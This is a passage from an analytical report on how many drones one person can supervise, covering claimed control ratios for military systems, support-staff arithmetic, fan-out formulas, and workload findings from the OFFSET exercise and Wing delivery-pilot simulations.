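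According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, one Atlas launch vehicle carries 48 drones, and a separate command vehicle can reportedly manage 96, or two full launchers. The broadcaster's film showed a much smaller task, in which the system had to pick out a command vehicle among three similar targets and attack it. So 96 is the stated capacity of the Atlas command vehicle, and the film does not establish that one person has directed that many drones through a mission. SlashGear notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with state ties, and that none of it has been independently verified.

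*Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters that take off over snowy forest, fly in formation and send pictures to people on the ground. The Swedish company Saab developed the control software for reconnaissance with the country's armed forces and defence agencies. A spokesperson said that a single operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The video does not show whether one person can keep up with the pictures from ten drones.

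Company announcements can make it easy to mistake the number of drones per station for the number per person. The Ukrainian company 3DTech offers a ground station that connects to up to five fibre-optic FPV drones. Delo.ua's *Українська 3DTech представила комплекс для керування роєм FPV-дронів* reports that up to three pilots can use the station at the same time and switch quickly between drones. With five drones and three pilots, the station would have fewer than two drones per pilot.

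In the other announcement, the American manufacturer Cummings Aerospace described a test in Oregon on 25 August 2026. One operator monitored two jet-powered Hellhound drones with inert payloads and could change or abort either flight. UA.News' *Cummings Aerospace demonstrates control of two Hellhound S3 drones from one controller* reports that the drones flew separate preset routes and did not coordinate. A company engineer had entered the routes beforehand, so the ratio of one operator to two drones does not include the planning.

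| System | Number claimed | What it counts | Task | Who reports it | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Drones in one group | Scouting and bombing | The Straits Times and Ukrainska Pravda, from the company and users | Combat, apart from the 25 |
| Pasika | None | Drones circling until ordered to strike | Attack | The Straits Times, from the company and a user | Combat |
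| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | Bombers assigned to one pilot | Bombing | Mukhina | Combat unit |
| Nemyx in Florida | 3 | Drones attacking separate targets | Attack | Auterion | Live-fire test |
| Rostec system | Up to 10 | Drones controlled at once | Attack | Sputnik, Russian state media | Claimed test |
| Atlas | Up to 96 | Capacity of a command vehicle | Reconnaissance and attack | SlashGear, from Chinese state television | Display, unverified |
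| Saab | 10 | Drones airborne in a video | Reconnaissance | Gosselin-Malo, from the company | Display |
| 3DTech station | Up to 5 | Drones connected to one station | Ambush and attack | Delo.ua, from the company | Product announcement |
| Hellhound | 2 | Drones monitored on preset routes | Test flight | UA.News, from the company | Test with inert payloads |

### The people outside the ratio

When software flies ten drones, people still have to charge their batteries, fit their explosives and carry them to the launch site. The amount of preparation depends mainly on how many drones take off, regardless of who controls them afterwards.

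Changing batteries can keep someone busy. Gosselin-Malo notes that the small drones typical of swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes. A unit that wants to keep ten of them in the air for an hour has to launch 20 flights, each with a charged battery, or one every three minutes. It also needs more than ten drones, because some will always be landing or getting ready.

One-way attack drones need no recovery, but someone has to arm each one. If an engineer takes five minutes per drone, arming ten takes 50 minutes, so a massed attack needs either several engineers or an early start. Faults add to the work, since about a quarter of the FPVs that Jajcay's team handled could not take off. At that rate, a crew has to prepare 13 or 14 to get ten into the air.

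Planners and analysts are easier to overlook because they may work far from the launch site. Swarmer's crew includes a planner, but a claim that mentions only the drone operator leaves the planner out. Ten camera drones also produce ten video streams that someone has to interpret. Recognition software can pick out possible targets, but a unit may still want an analyst to compare them with other intelligence.

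For large drones, the ratio can leave out many people. Older types can need 150 to 200 people each for sustained operations, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, according to the RUSI commentary on one-to-many control. Letting one pilot fly two such aircraft would remove only a small part of that total.

On long flights, one control post may need several people working in shifts. Israel's Aeronautics Group has demonstrated one operator controlling several of its Orbiter drones from a single ground station. Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* gives the Orbiter 4 an endurance of 24 hours. Nobody can supervise for that long, so with eight-hour shifts the post needs three people a day, before allowing for illness and leave.

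Exercises also need people a combat unit would not have, such as safety observers who watch for aircraft leaving the test area and engineers who stand by to restart software. DARPA's OFFSET exercise, a large American swarm trial, relied on a support crew. A combat unit would instead need guards, drivers and people to bring up more drones, so a headcount from one setting doesn't apply to the other.

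Some of the work happens outside the unit. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) attribute the results of Ukraine's drone forces to a much wider "crew" of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. Software developers also contribute, and a unit depends on them more as software does more of the flying. The RUSI commentary cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures.

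### When total staffing falls

A simple sum shows how much a better ratio can save. Let *N* be the number of drones, *R* the number each supervisor controls, *s* the number of support staff each drone needs, and *F* the people a unit needs regardless of how many drones it flies. The total is then:

*N*/*R* + *sN* + *F*

A hypothetical unit has 12 drones, six support workers (one for every two drones), and four planners and analysts. With a pilot for each drone, it needs 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 people. If each supervisor controls four drones, the total drops to 3 + 6 + 4 = 13. If one supervisor controls all 12, the total is 11. Going from four drones per supervisor to 12 triples the ratio but saves only two people, compared with the nine saved by going from one drone per person to four.

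The savings can disappear if the drones become harder to look after. Suppose controlling all 12 from one post requires extra radios and more complicated software, so that every four drones need three support workers instead of two. The unit then needs 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 people, one more than it did with three supervisors. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th unmanned systems brigade, gives a real example in Mukhina's article, warning that automated launch from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people.

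The bombers of Lasar's Group give a rough example of this sum. A raid by five bombers, each with the three-person crew described earlier, takes 15 people. If one pilot controls all five and the other two members of each crew are still needed, the raid takes 11. The control ratio rises fivefold, while the number of people falls by about a quarter. That reduction is still useful to an army short of trained pilots.

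The people who remain may also have the more dangerous jobs, such as arming drones in the open. DroneXL (2026) reports that Lasar's Group keeps its pilots in bunkers in the rear while separate ground crews deploy the bombers. According to RUSI's commentary, one-to-many control will reduce the number of operators near the front. That is plausible, but people will still have to arm and launch drones there unless those tasks are automated too.

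Commanders may prefer to keep the unit the same size and fly more drones. With four drones per supervisor, the 22 people in the example could fly 24 drones instead of 12, using six supervisors, 12 support workers and the same four planners and analysts. Ukraine wants both more drones in the air and fewer people needed for each, so it would probably use some of the gain to fly more drones and some to reduce staffing.

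Autonomy can also reduce the number of people needed without changing the ratio. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law says that adding automatic target tracking to a cheap drone makes it two to four times as effective. Sine Engineering claims that in hard missions one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler ones. If these manufacturers are right, a crew that still flies one drone at a time needs fewer flights for each target, and therefore less arming, carrying and repair work. This gain would show up in the number of people per destroyed target, but not in the number of drones per person.

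Published unit structures would settle much of this, but no armed force appears to have released a full staffing table for a swarm unit, and the available descriptions are partial. Swarmer's three roles all concern planning and control, so either someone outside the count loads the bombs or those three people do it alongside their other duties. Atlas, at its full capacity of 96 drones, would need two launch vehicles, a command vehicle and a support vehicle for supplies and maintenance. With only a driver in each vehicle, that is four people, or 24 drones per person, not counting any extra people needed to reload the launchers.

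Trials by Western armies have not produced a standard structure either. In June 2026, Australian, British and American soldiers tested swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a team of soldiers programming and deploying the drones. One was a drone operator serving as second-in-command of a section, a small infantry unit. An army could give each section its own drones and supervisor, or group the supervisors in a specialist unit with shared technicians. Shared technicians would have less idle time, but drones kept with a section could take off sooner.

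The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that armies would have to redesign their doctrine, force structures, training and supply chains to get the full benefit from autonomous drones, and that a major war might not leave time to do it. Until they make those changes, armies may just add new control systems to existing crews, so that one person supervises the drones from a screen while the rest of the crew still supports the drones.

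## Calculating how many drones one person can supervise

Supervisors have limited time to divide among the drones in the air, no matter how large their support crew is. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began trying to calculate fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can handle while performance stays acceptable. If a unit chooses a control ratio higher than the fan-out, some drones will go too long without attention.

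### Neglect time and interaction time

The calculation needs two durations. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to a drone to restore its performance. Someone has to define "acceptable", which for a camera drone searching a wood might mean covering ground that no other drone has searched.

Suppose such a drone can search for nine minutes before it needs a new area, and the supervisor takes one minute to assign one. After redirecting the first drone, the supervisor has nine minutes until it needs attention again. That is enough time to redirect nine others, so the supervisor can handle ten in all. With *FO* for fan-out, *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time, the formula is:

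*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

The division gives the number of other drones the operator can attend to during one drone's neglect time, and the "+ 1" counts that first drone. If a drone needs constant attention, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one, as when an operator flies by hand. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time, and better displays shorten interaction time. In the example, doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would each raise the fan-out from ten to 19.

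The formula roughly fits the Lasar's Group raids described earlier. With 25 minutes of automatic flight and an assumed five minutes of the pilot's attention per strike, it gives six bombers per pilot, close to the group's maximum of five.

The simple formula assumes an ideal supervisor. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo describe this supervisor as someone who turns to each robot at the exact moment its performance drops to the lower limit, leaves it as soon as performance is good enough again, and never gets distracted. They add that real operators rarely behave like this.

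An ideal supervisor also never rests, and ten drones that each need one minute in every ten would keep that person busy the whole time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit would allow the supervisor in this example at most seven drones.

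### Measuring activity instead of neglect

Neglect time is hard to measure, as Olsen and Wood (2004) found in *Fan-out*. They first placed a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The neglect times they got were much longer than those in actual use. People redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and set short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones.

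Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (*AT*), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

*FO* = *AT*/*IT*, where *AT* = *O* × *IT* + *NT*

The overlap, *O*, is the share of interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car has an overlap of one, because it keeps moving while the driver steers. It also has almost no neglect time, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot has an overlap of zero, because it stands idle while someone sets it up, but it may then run for months.

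If the camera drones in the example keep searching while the supervisor redirects them, their activity time is ten minutes and both formulas give ten drones. If they hover idle during that minute, their activity time is nine minutes and Olsen and Wood's formula gives nine drones. Their formula counts the drones doing useful work at any moment, while the simple formula also counts the one receiving instructions.

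To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could handle and counted how many were active on average. Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in a maze with 18 robots. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. When the researchers reduced the density of obstacles from 35 to 22 percent, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

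The controls and the robots' software were the same in both mazes, so fan-out depends on the task as well as the system. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average number active from 2.5 to 0.9, because they ran into obstacles sooner. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll cut the figure for planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. A supervisor who can handle ten drones over open fields may therefore manage far fewer in a town, or with the same display on a phone.

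These experiments support the formula without proving it. Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interaction because much of it happens in a person's head. Instead, they divided activity time by measured fan-out and checked whether the result stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. It mostly stayed the same, but not when people were struggling to keep even one robot going. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing.

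### Three kinds of waiting

Wait time is how long a drone that needs attention goes without it. Cummings and Mitchell divide these delays into three kinds.

Interaction wait occurs after the supervisor has turned to the drone but is still working out what is wrong and what to do. Queue wait occurs while the supervisor is busy with another drone. The third kind comes from lost situation awareness, when a drone has a problem and the supervisor hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the formula as follows:

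*WT* = Σ*WTQ* + Σ*WTSA*

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT*(*WTI*) + *WT*) + 1

*WTQ* is the wait in each queue, *WTSA* is the wait in each period of lost situation awareness, and the Σ signs mean that these waits are summed. *WTI* is the interaction wait. The brackets around it show that it is already part of the interaction time, not that it is a multiplier, so only the other two waits add to the denominator.

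Cummings and Mitchell tested the revised formula in a simulation with 12 people, mostly officer cadets or serving officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. Each person supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the person watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire.

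Groups of three people used different planning aids. One was a text table of the schedule, and another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. A third warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them. The most automated version armed and fired unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

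Waits due to lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 for queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. In the harder session, including waits in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the planning aid. The drop was still 36 percent under management by exception, where the software handled arming and firing but people still had to notice when a drone was heading for danger or would miss its target.

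Unexpectedly, users of the version that suggested schedule changes became absorbed in improving the schedule when they had nothing urgent to do. They missed problems elsewhere, which piled up into long queues. By the revised formula, these people could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

Three people used each planning aid, so one unusually slow person could shift a result considerably. The researchers also measured lost awareness indirectly. They recorded it whenever a drone had a problem and the person was doing nothing, which would have included someone who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it. Still, lost awareness accounted for so much of the waiting that some misclassification would probably not change the main finding. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a more cautious upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not a forecast.

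### Why averages mislead

In the search example, with nine minutes of neglect time, one minute of interaction and no waiting, the supervisor can handle ten drones. If each drone also waits two minutes before every interaction, the formula gives 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four drones.

Two minutes is a realistic delay, even for a supervisor who notices every problem immediately. The simple formula assumes that the drones need help in turn, exactly one minute apart. But nine minutes and one minute may be only averages, with both times varying randomly as waiting-line models usually assume, so that there are many short intervals and a few long ones. In that case, a standard queueing calculation for ten drones gives an average wait of two minutes. At least four drones need help at once 29 percent of the time, and the supervisor can't make up for these busy periods with the roughly 17 percent of the time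 when no drone needs help.

The revised formula's result depends on how many drones the supervisor was handling during the measurements of waiting time. In the same calculation with only four drones, the average queue wait falls to about 20 seconds. Putting that wait into the formula gives a fan-out of between seven and eight instead of four. Measurements from an overloaded supervisor will therefore make the limit look too low.

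Averages are even less useful when one cause affects many drones. Suppose jamming disrupts all ten at once, and the supervisor takes a minute to sort out each one. The average wait is four and a half minutes, but three drones wait more than six. If the drones can hold position for only six minutes, those three will wait too long.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared the formulas with what people achieved. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that had to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, and teams of six and eight left more robots behind when time ran out. The researchers concluded that the best number was between four and six.

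They then used measurements from each team size to predict the fan-out. The simple formula gave higher estimates with measurements from larger teams, because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots kept adjusting their routes, while people with eight left them alone until they reached their goals. The formula with wait times gave fairly consistent estimates, but they were too low. They tested four methods, and none consistently predicted the observed fan-out of four to six.

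Crandall and Cummings thought one of the methods predicted too early a peak because it used average times instead of the full spread. Their computer simulation used the full spread and accounted for how people chose which robot to help next. Its predictions matched the observed results reasonably well, though they were slightly pessimistic and became less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured. An army that wants to know whether one person can supervise 12 drones should therefore test people with about 12 rather than extrapolate from a trial with two.

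### Numbers from earlier experiments

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 comparison, lists the maximum number of vehicles one person effectively controlled in each of nine experimental conditions. The software handled flight control in every condition, and the table shows how much it did beyond that.

| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
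|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones without further aids | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot for navigation | Software, by consent | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person | Software, by consent | 2 |
| Drones in tests of consent and exception | Software, by consent or exception | Software, by consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that proposed their own plans | Software, by consent | Software, by consent | 4 |
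| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, by consent | Software offered options or asked for consent | 5 |
| Munitions that searched for targets | Software alone | Software, by consent or exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, by exception | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, by consent | 12 |

People controlled four or five vehicles when software proposed routes and mission decisions but usually waited for approval. They controlled eight or more only when the software could navigate without approval. But the jobs also differed in other ways. The search munitions and cruise missiles were fast one-way weapons, and the air traffic controllers had no sensors or weapons to manage. The table therefore doesn't show that more automation alone would let a person supervise 12 reconnaissance drones instead of four.

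In most of the studies, expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable. The 2007 comparison also describes a stricter estimate for combat drones, which added up penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays. The best number was between two and four, and performance became much worse beyond about five. So a person may be able to manage five drones but get better results with three. Whetten and colleagues cite a range that extends to 12–16 robots per person, but caution that maximising fan-out may not maximise what the whole team achieves.

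*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares a calculated limit with the performance of six experienced pilots. It introduces a mixed-reality headset display that shows drones above a miniature model of a city. The calculated fan-out for simulated building inspections was 10.6 drones. The pilots then supervised five, ten and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. They had to keep the drones safe, deal with lost satellite navigation and inspect as many marked points as possible.

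The researchers paused the simulation to ask the pilots what was happening. On a scale from zero to one, awareness of the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Awareness of the mission's overall progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped trying to improve the plan and reacted to alerts instead. One licensed pilot said ten would be "pushing it" and he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

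But the total number of points inspected kept rising. The averages of 39.6 points per drone with five drones, 38.2 with ten and 32.1 with 15 imply totals of about 200, 380 and 480. There were only 532 points to inspect, so the fall in output per drone may partly reflect a shortage of work. The pilots had not reached their limit at 15 drones when judged by points inspected, but they had passed it somewhere between five and ten when judged by how well they knew the drones' condition. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six pilots, but a commander would still have to decide which measure mattered more.

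Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper limit for reliable automation and consider five to ten drones more realistic. In real flights, radio delays and poor video would lengthen interaction time, and position errors would interrupt the drones' autonomous work. Their inspection task also had no enemy trying to jam or shoot down the drones.

### Commanding a swarm as a group

All these formulas assume that the drones work independently on separate tasks, so each new drone adds work for the supervisor. A swarm is supposed to prevent this. If one command redirects ten drones that divide the wood among themselves, the supervisor spends one minute on the group instead of ten minutes on its members. By the simple formula, a person who could handle ten separate drones could handle ten such groups, or 100 drones.

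Engineers at the American defence company Northrop Grumman designed a system on this principle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at a November 2021 exercise in OFFSET, the American swarm trial mentioned earlier. The user selected prepared tactics with gestures, and software turned them into actions for each vehicle. The total of 174 vehicles was reported by the system's builders and doesn't show how well one person could follow what they were all doing. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies from the same programme, one person could supervise 100 robots, but measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

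With group control, adding robots can also keep helping instead of reaching a plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found no plateau in some tasks. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one written sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, into a mission for up to five drones. The software returns the location of each incident with supporting pictures, so the person doesn't have to plan each route or watch every video stream.

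However, shared tasks don't always save attention. Taranta and colleagues point out that the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots when the robots' actions depend closely on one another. In their example, a person steers two vehicles pushing the corners of a box and has to keep switching between them to move it straight. Software can take over this coordination, but a failure in one drone may affect the others, as in the Russian swarm with coloured wings.

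Faults and doubtful reports also draw a supervisor's attention back to individual robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet of robots designed to explore underground spaces with very little human input. During the first field deployment, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team later added a joystick and a way to send an individual robot to a chosen point. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern among drone pilots, who watched the whole fleet until an alert came, zoomed in on one drone to fix the problem, and then returned to the overview.

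Even rare problems of this kind can limit how many drones one person can supervise. Suppose a supervisor spends one minute in every ten commanding the swarm as a whole, which leaves 54 minutes an hour for individual drones. If each drone needs one minute of attention an hour, the supervisor can handle at most 54 drones. If each needs one minute every 15 minutes, the maximum is 13. Both figures assume that the supervisor never rests and that no two drones need help at once.

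Attack decisions can take even more time. If 40 attack drones find targets at the same time and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each target, management by consent will take 20 minutes, and some targets may have moved by then. Approving all 40 attacks with a single command would take seconds, but the supervisor would not have checked any target individually.

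## Mental workload in studies of supervisors

The fan-out formulas account for a supervisor's time but not for mental effort. Deciding whether a truck is an ambulance takes more effort than sending a drone to its next search area, even if each takes 30 seconds. Researchers therefore also try to measure mental workload. Their results look contradictory, because most people in one laboratory test gave up with three drones, while in other studies one person coped with 70 to 100.

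### Three ways to measure workload

The simplest way to measure mental workload is to ask people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, people rate a task's demands and their own effort, usually once the task is over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that this timing makes the questionnaire unsuitable for adjusting a system while someone is using it.

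Other researchers interrupt people every few minutes to ask for a workload rating from one to seven. This shows how workload changes, but the questions add to the work, and ratings can be missing for the moments that matter most. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) had planned to collect a rating at 12:40 on one test day but missed it because of a distraction, and workload turned out to be high at that moment.

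Researchers can also estimate workload from sensors worn on the body, without asking the supervisor questions. A chest strap records heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone records speech, and special glasses can record eye movements and blinks. Software trained on data from earlier experiments turns the readings into a workload estimate every few seconds. The roboticist Julie Adams and her group at Oregon State University estimate several components separately, such as cognitive, visual and physical workload. They combine these into a score from 0 to 100 and treat 60 or more as overload.

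This method can mislead because the heart speeds up for many reasons. At the start of a demonstration for important visitors, one supervisor's physical workload was estimated at 61 from the sensor data, although the supervisor had rated the physical effort at only two out of seven. Adams and colleagues attributed the high estimate to stress.

A task model needs no test subjects. An analyst lists everything a job involves and gives each activity a workload value, and software such as IMPRINT Pro adds up the values over a simulated shift. Armies can use such models before a system exists, but the answer depends on the assumptions. IMPRINT Pro normally adds the same amount for every extra drone. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, replaced this rule for a study of delivery pilots. They reasoned that people scan a crowded screen efficiently, so each extra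 drone should add less work than the one before:

*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

Here *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* sets how fast workload grows. With the researchers' value of 0.5 for *r*, workload rises by about 17 percent from 30 drones to 76, whereas the usual rule would multiply it by two and a half. Even with this slower growth, the full model predicted average workload scores of 78 for 30 drones and 92 for 76, both far into overload. When pilots did the job, the sensors gave scores of about 29 with either number of drones.

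None of these methods measures how well someone does the job. A supervisor can work hard and succeed, or feel relaxed because they haven't noticed a problem.

### The OFFSET exercise

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final exercise of its OFFSET programme at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots into a mock town to gather clues, deal with simulated enemies, and find and secure an important target. Northrop Grumman led one team. Raytheon BBN led the other, working with Oregon State University and the company SIFT. This second team measured the workload of its two supervisors, whom it called swarm commanders.

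The supervisor worked in an upstairs room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset. It showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like a military sand table, which the supervisor could turn, enlarge or drag with two hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle showed its battery level, equipment, radio link and current task. Panels on either side listed the tasks under way and the hazards found. The supervisor had no live video because poor pictures and limited bandwidth had made it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises.

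Most commands were "tactics", prepared behaviours much like the plays described earlier. To search the outside of a building, the supervisor could point at it, choose a tactic called Surveil and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. The supervisor could also pick each vehicle by hand, which took longer.

Before each shift, the team combined many tactics into a mission plan with several phases, and the supervisor started each phase with a signal. A typical plan was to search the town, then locate the target, then secure it. The vehicles planned their own routes, and aircraft flew back on their own after finishing a task.

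Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes, but their figure of 100 counts every vehicle that took part at some point, including simulated ones. On 16 November, when visitors attended, the team had 91 real vehicles ready. In the first 35 minutes the supervisor sent out 74, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the supervisor sent out 103 different vehicles, so at least 12 of those were simulated. Fewer were active at any one moment, because the aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemies quickly put many vehicles out of action.

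The largest shift, on 18 November, had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, of which 110 took part. But two supervisors shared the work, and the researchers measured the workload of only one. The paper says in one passage that the team recorded no workload data for this shift, but it lists 1,046 estimates in a results table, all of them normal. The vehicle log was also faulty, since its count of vehicles with a task never went down.

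None of the measurements come from a shift in which one person alone sent out 100 real vehicles. One person did direct more than 100 if simulated vehicles count, and arguably they should, because the supervisor commanded them in the same way as real ones. However, real vehicles blocked one another's paths and fell out of the sky, which simulated ones never did.

Over 12 shifts, the sensors produced 12,181 usable estimates of overall workload, one every five seconds. Of these, 377 (3.1 percent) showed overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper's figure of 3.2 percent seems to come from dividing 377 by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

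Overload was more common while the visitors watched, appearing in 16 percent of the estimates, compared with 5 percent during the rest of that shift. During the visit, the supervisor was launching as many vehicles as possible and, to keep the display lively, stepped in to free blocked vehicles that would normally have had time to get free on their own.

The longest period of overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when hardly anything was moving. The radio network kept failing, and the supervisor was trying to get commands through to a restarted system with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same person was supervising more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. At least for this supervisor, an unresponsive system was harder to handle than a large, responsive swarm.

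The supervisors' own accounts agree with this. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. In an early shift with both real and simulated aircraft, the software assigned either kind to a task, so the supervisor had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake might launch a real aircraft near the safety crew. In another shift, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the supervisor said. Both supervisors also found it tiring to place a ground robot precisely enough to disable an enemy device, and to answer colleagues who switched between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

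One reason to treat the 3.1 percent with caution is that both supervisors had helped to develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably have found the job harder.

The measurements also had large gaps. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the researchers added a fixed value for visual workload, taken from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That value could not rise as the display filled with vehicles, even though one supervisor considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter repeatedly stopped recording, so the researchers used model values for speech as well on several shifts. On the five shifts when the meter worked for a while, only 22 percent of its readings were good, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from a similar range.

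The task was easier than combat in one respect, because printed markers that cameras can read easily stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. The supervisor therefore rarely had to judge whether the software had recognised something correctly. Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors or video streams could add to the workload.

Other people also did much of the work. They swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the computer that passed on commands, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived aircraft hit by simulated enemies. A team member often told the supervisor which tactics to use, so the supervisor did not make all the mission decisions. The paper reports that the supervisors completed their missions but gives no count of targets found or missed.

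### Delivery pilots with 30 or 76 drones

Wing is a drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and its pilots already supervise several drones each. Adams's group worked with the company to test whether a pilot's workload depends on how many drones are flying. The results were meant to help regulators as well as researchers, and Wing would benefit if regulators allowed more drones per pilot.

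Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator, the control interface, the procedures manual and the training centre where the tests took place. Its staff also triggered some of the simulated events. Funding came through the University Space Research Association, and the report carries a disclaimer that names NASA.

Six licensed Wing pilots each supervised two simulated hours of deliveries over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. In the first hour, they had 25 to 30 drones in the air. Half the pilots had drones flying from ten bases and half from 24. In the second hour, all the pilots had 24 bases and a target of 80 to 100 drones. The actual number of drones averaged 76, with about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

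Each hour had three quiet periods and three with a complication. In one of these, a crewed aircraft came near the delivery area, and in another, two did. In the remaining one, the weather turned bad enough that the pilot should pause deliveries.

Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload, which averaged 28.5 with few drones and ten bases, 29.4 with few drones and 24 bases, and 29.2 with many drones. A single crewed aircraft raised workload slightly, by a similar amount with few drones or many. When two crewed aircraft appeared, having more drones brought a reliable but very small increase, mostly in the later minutes. No pilot's estimated workload came near overload.

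The pilots' duties largely explain this. The drones collected parcels, delivered them and flew home without input from the pilots. A pilot could pause deliveries, which stopped new departures, or order drones to land immediately, which happens so rarely that the researchers left it out of the experiment. Pilots in the experiment therefore never had to make a decision about a particular drone, and pausing took the same effort whether 30 were flying or 90. They looked at the display of crewed aircraft more than twice as often as at Wing's own display. Most of their work was watching for crewed aircraft, and the number of these did not depend on how many parcels Wing was delivering.

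The order of the sessions could have hidden some effect of the extra drones. Every pilot flew the session with many drones second, after an hour of practice. Several said they found the start of the first session harder because they didn't know what to expect. Pilots consulted the manual or asked a question 289 times in the first session and only 38 times in the second. If practice reduced workload while the extra drones increased it, the two effects may have cancelled out.

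With only six pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest increase in workload. But scores near 29 are so far below 60 that only a very large undetected increase would have overloaded anyone. The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots can monitor about 76 reliable delivery drones in a simulator for an hour without overload.

Adams and colleagues go further and say their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That is too broad a conclusion from one job in which the drones needed no individual help. The researchers chose factors for Phase I that they expected to have little effect. For Phase II, they planned to vary others that might matter more, such as the size of the area, the spacing of the drones, and the variety of the terrain.

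### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The number of drones in a real swarm changes during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 people in total. Each person watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. A few seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. The viewer then had to name its colour and rate the workload from one to seven.

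In one study, 16 people saw between four and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from clip to clip. In the other, 18 people saw between eight and 24, and the number could change by as many as 16. The researchers compared each rating with ratings of the same number of drones when the number had not changed from the previous clip.

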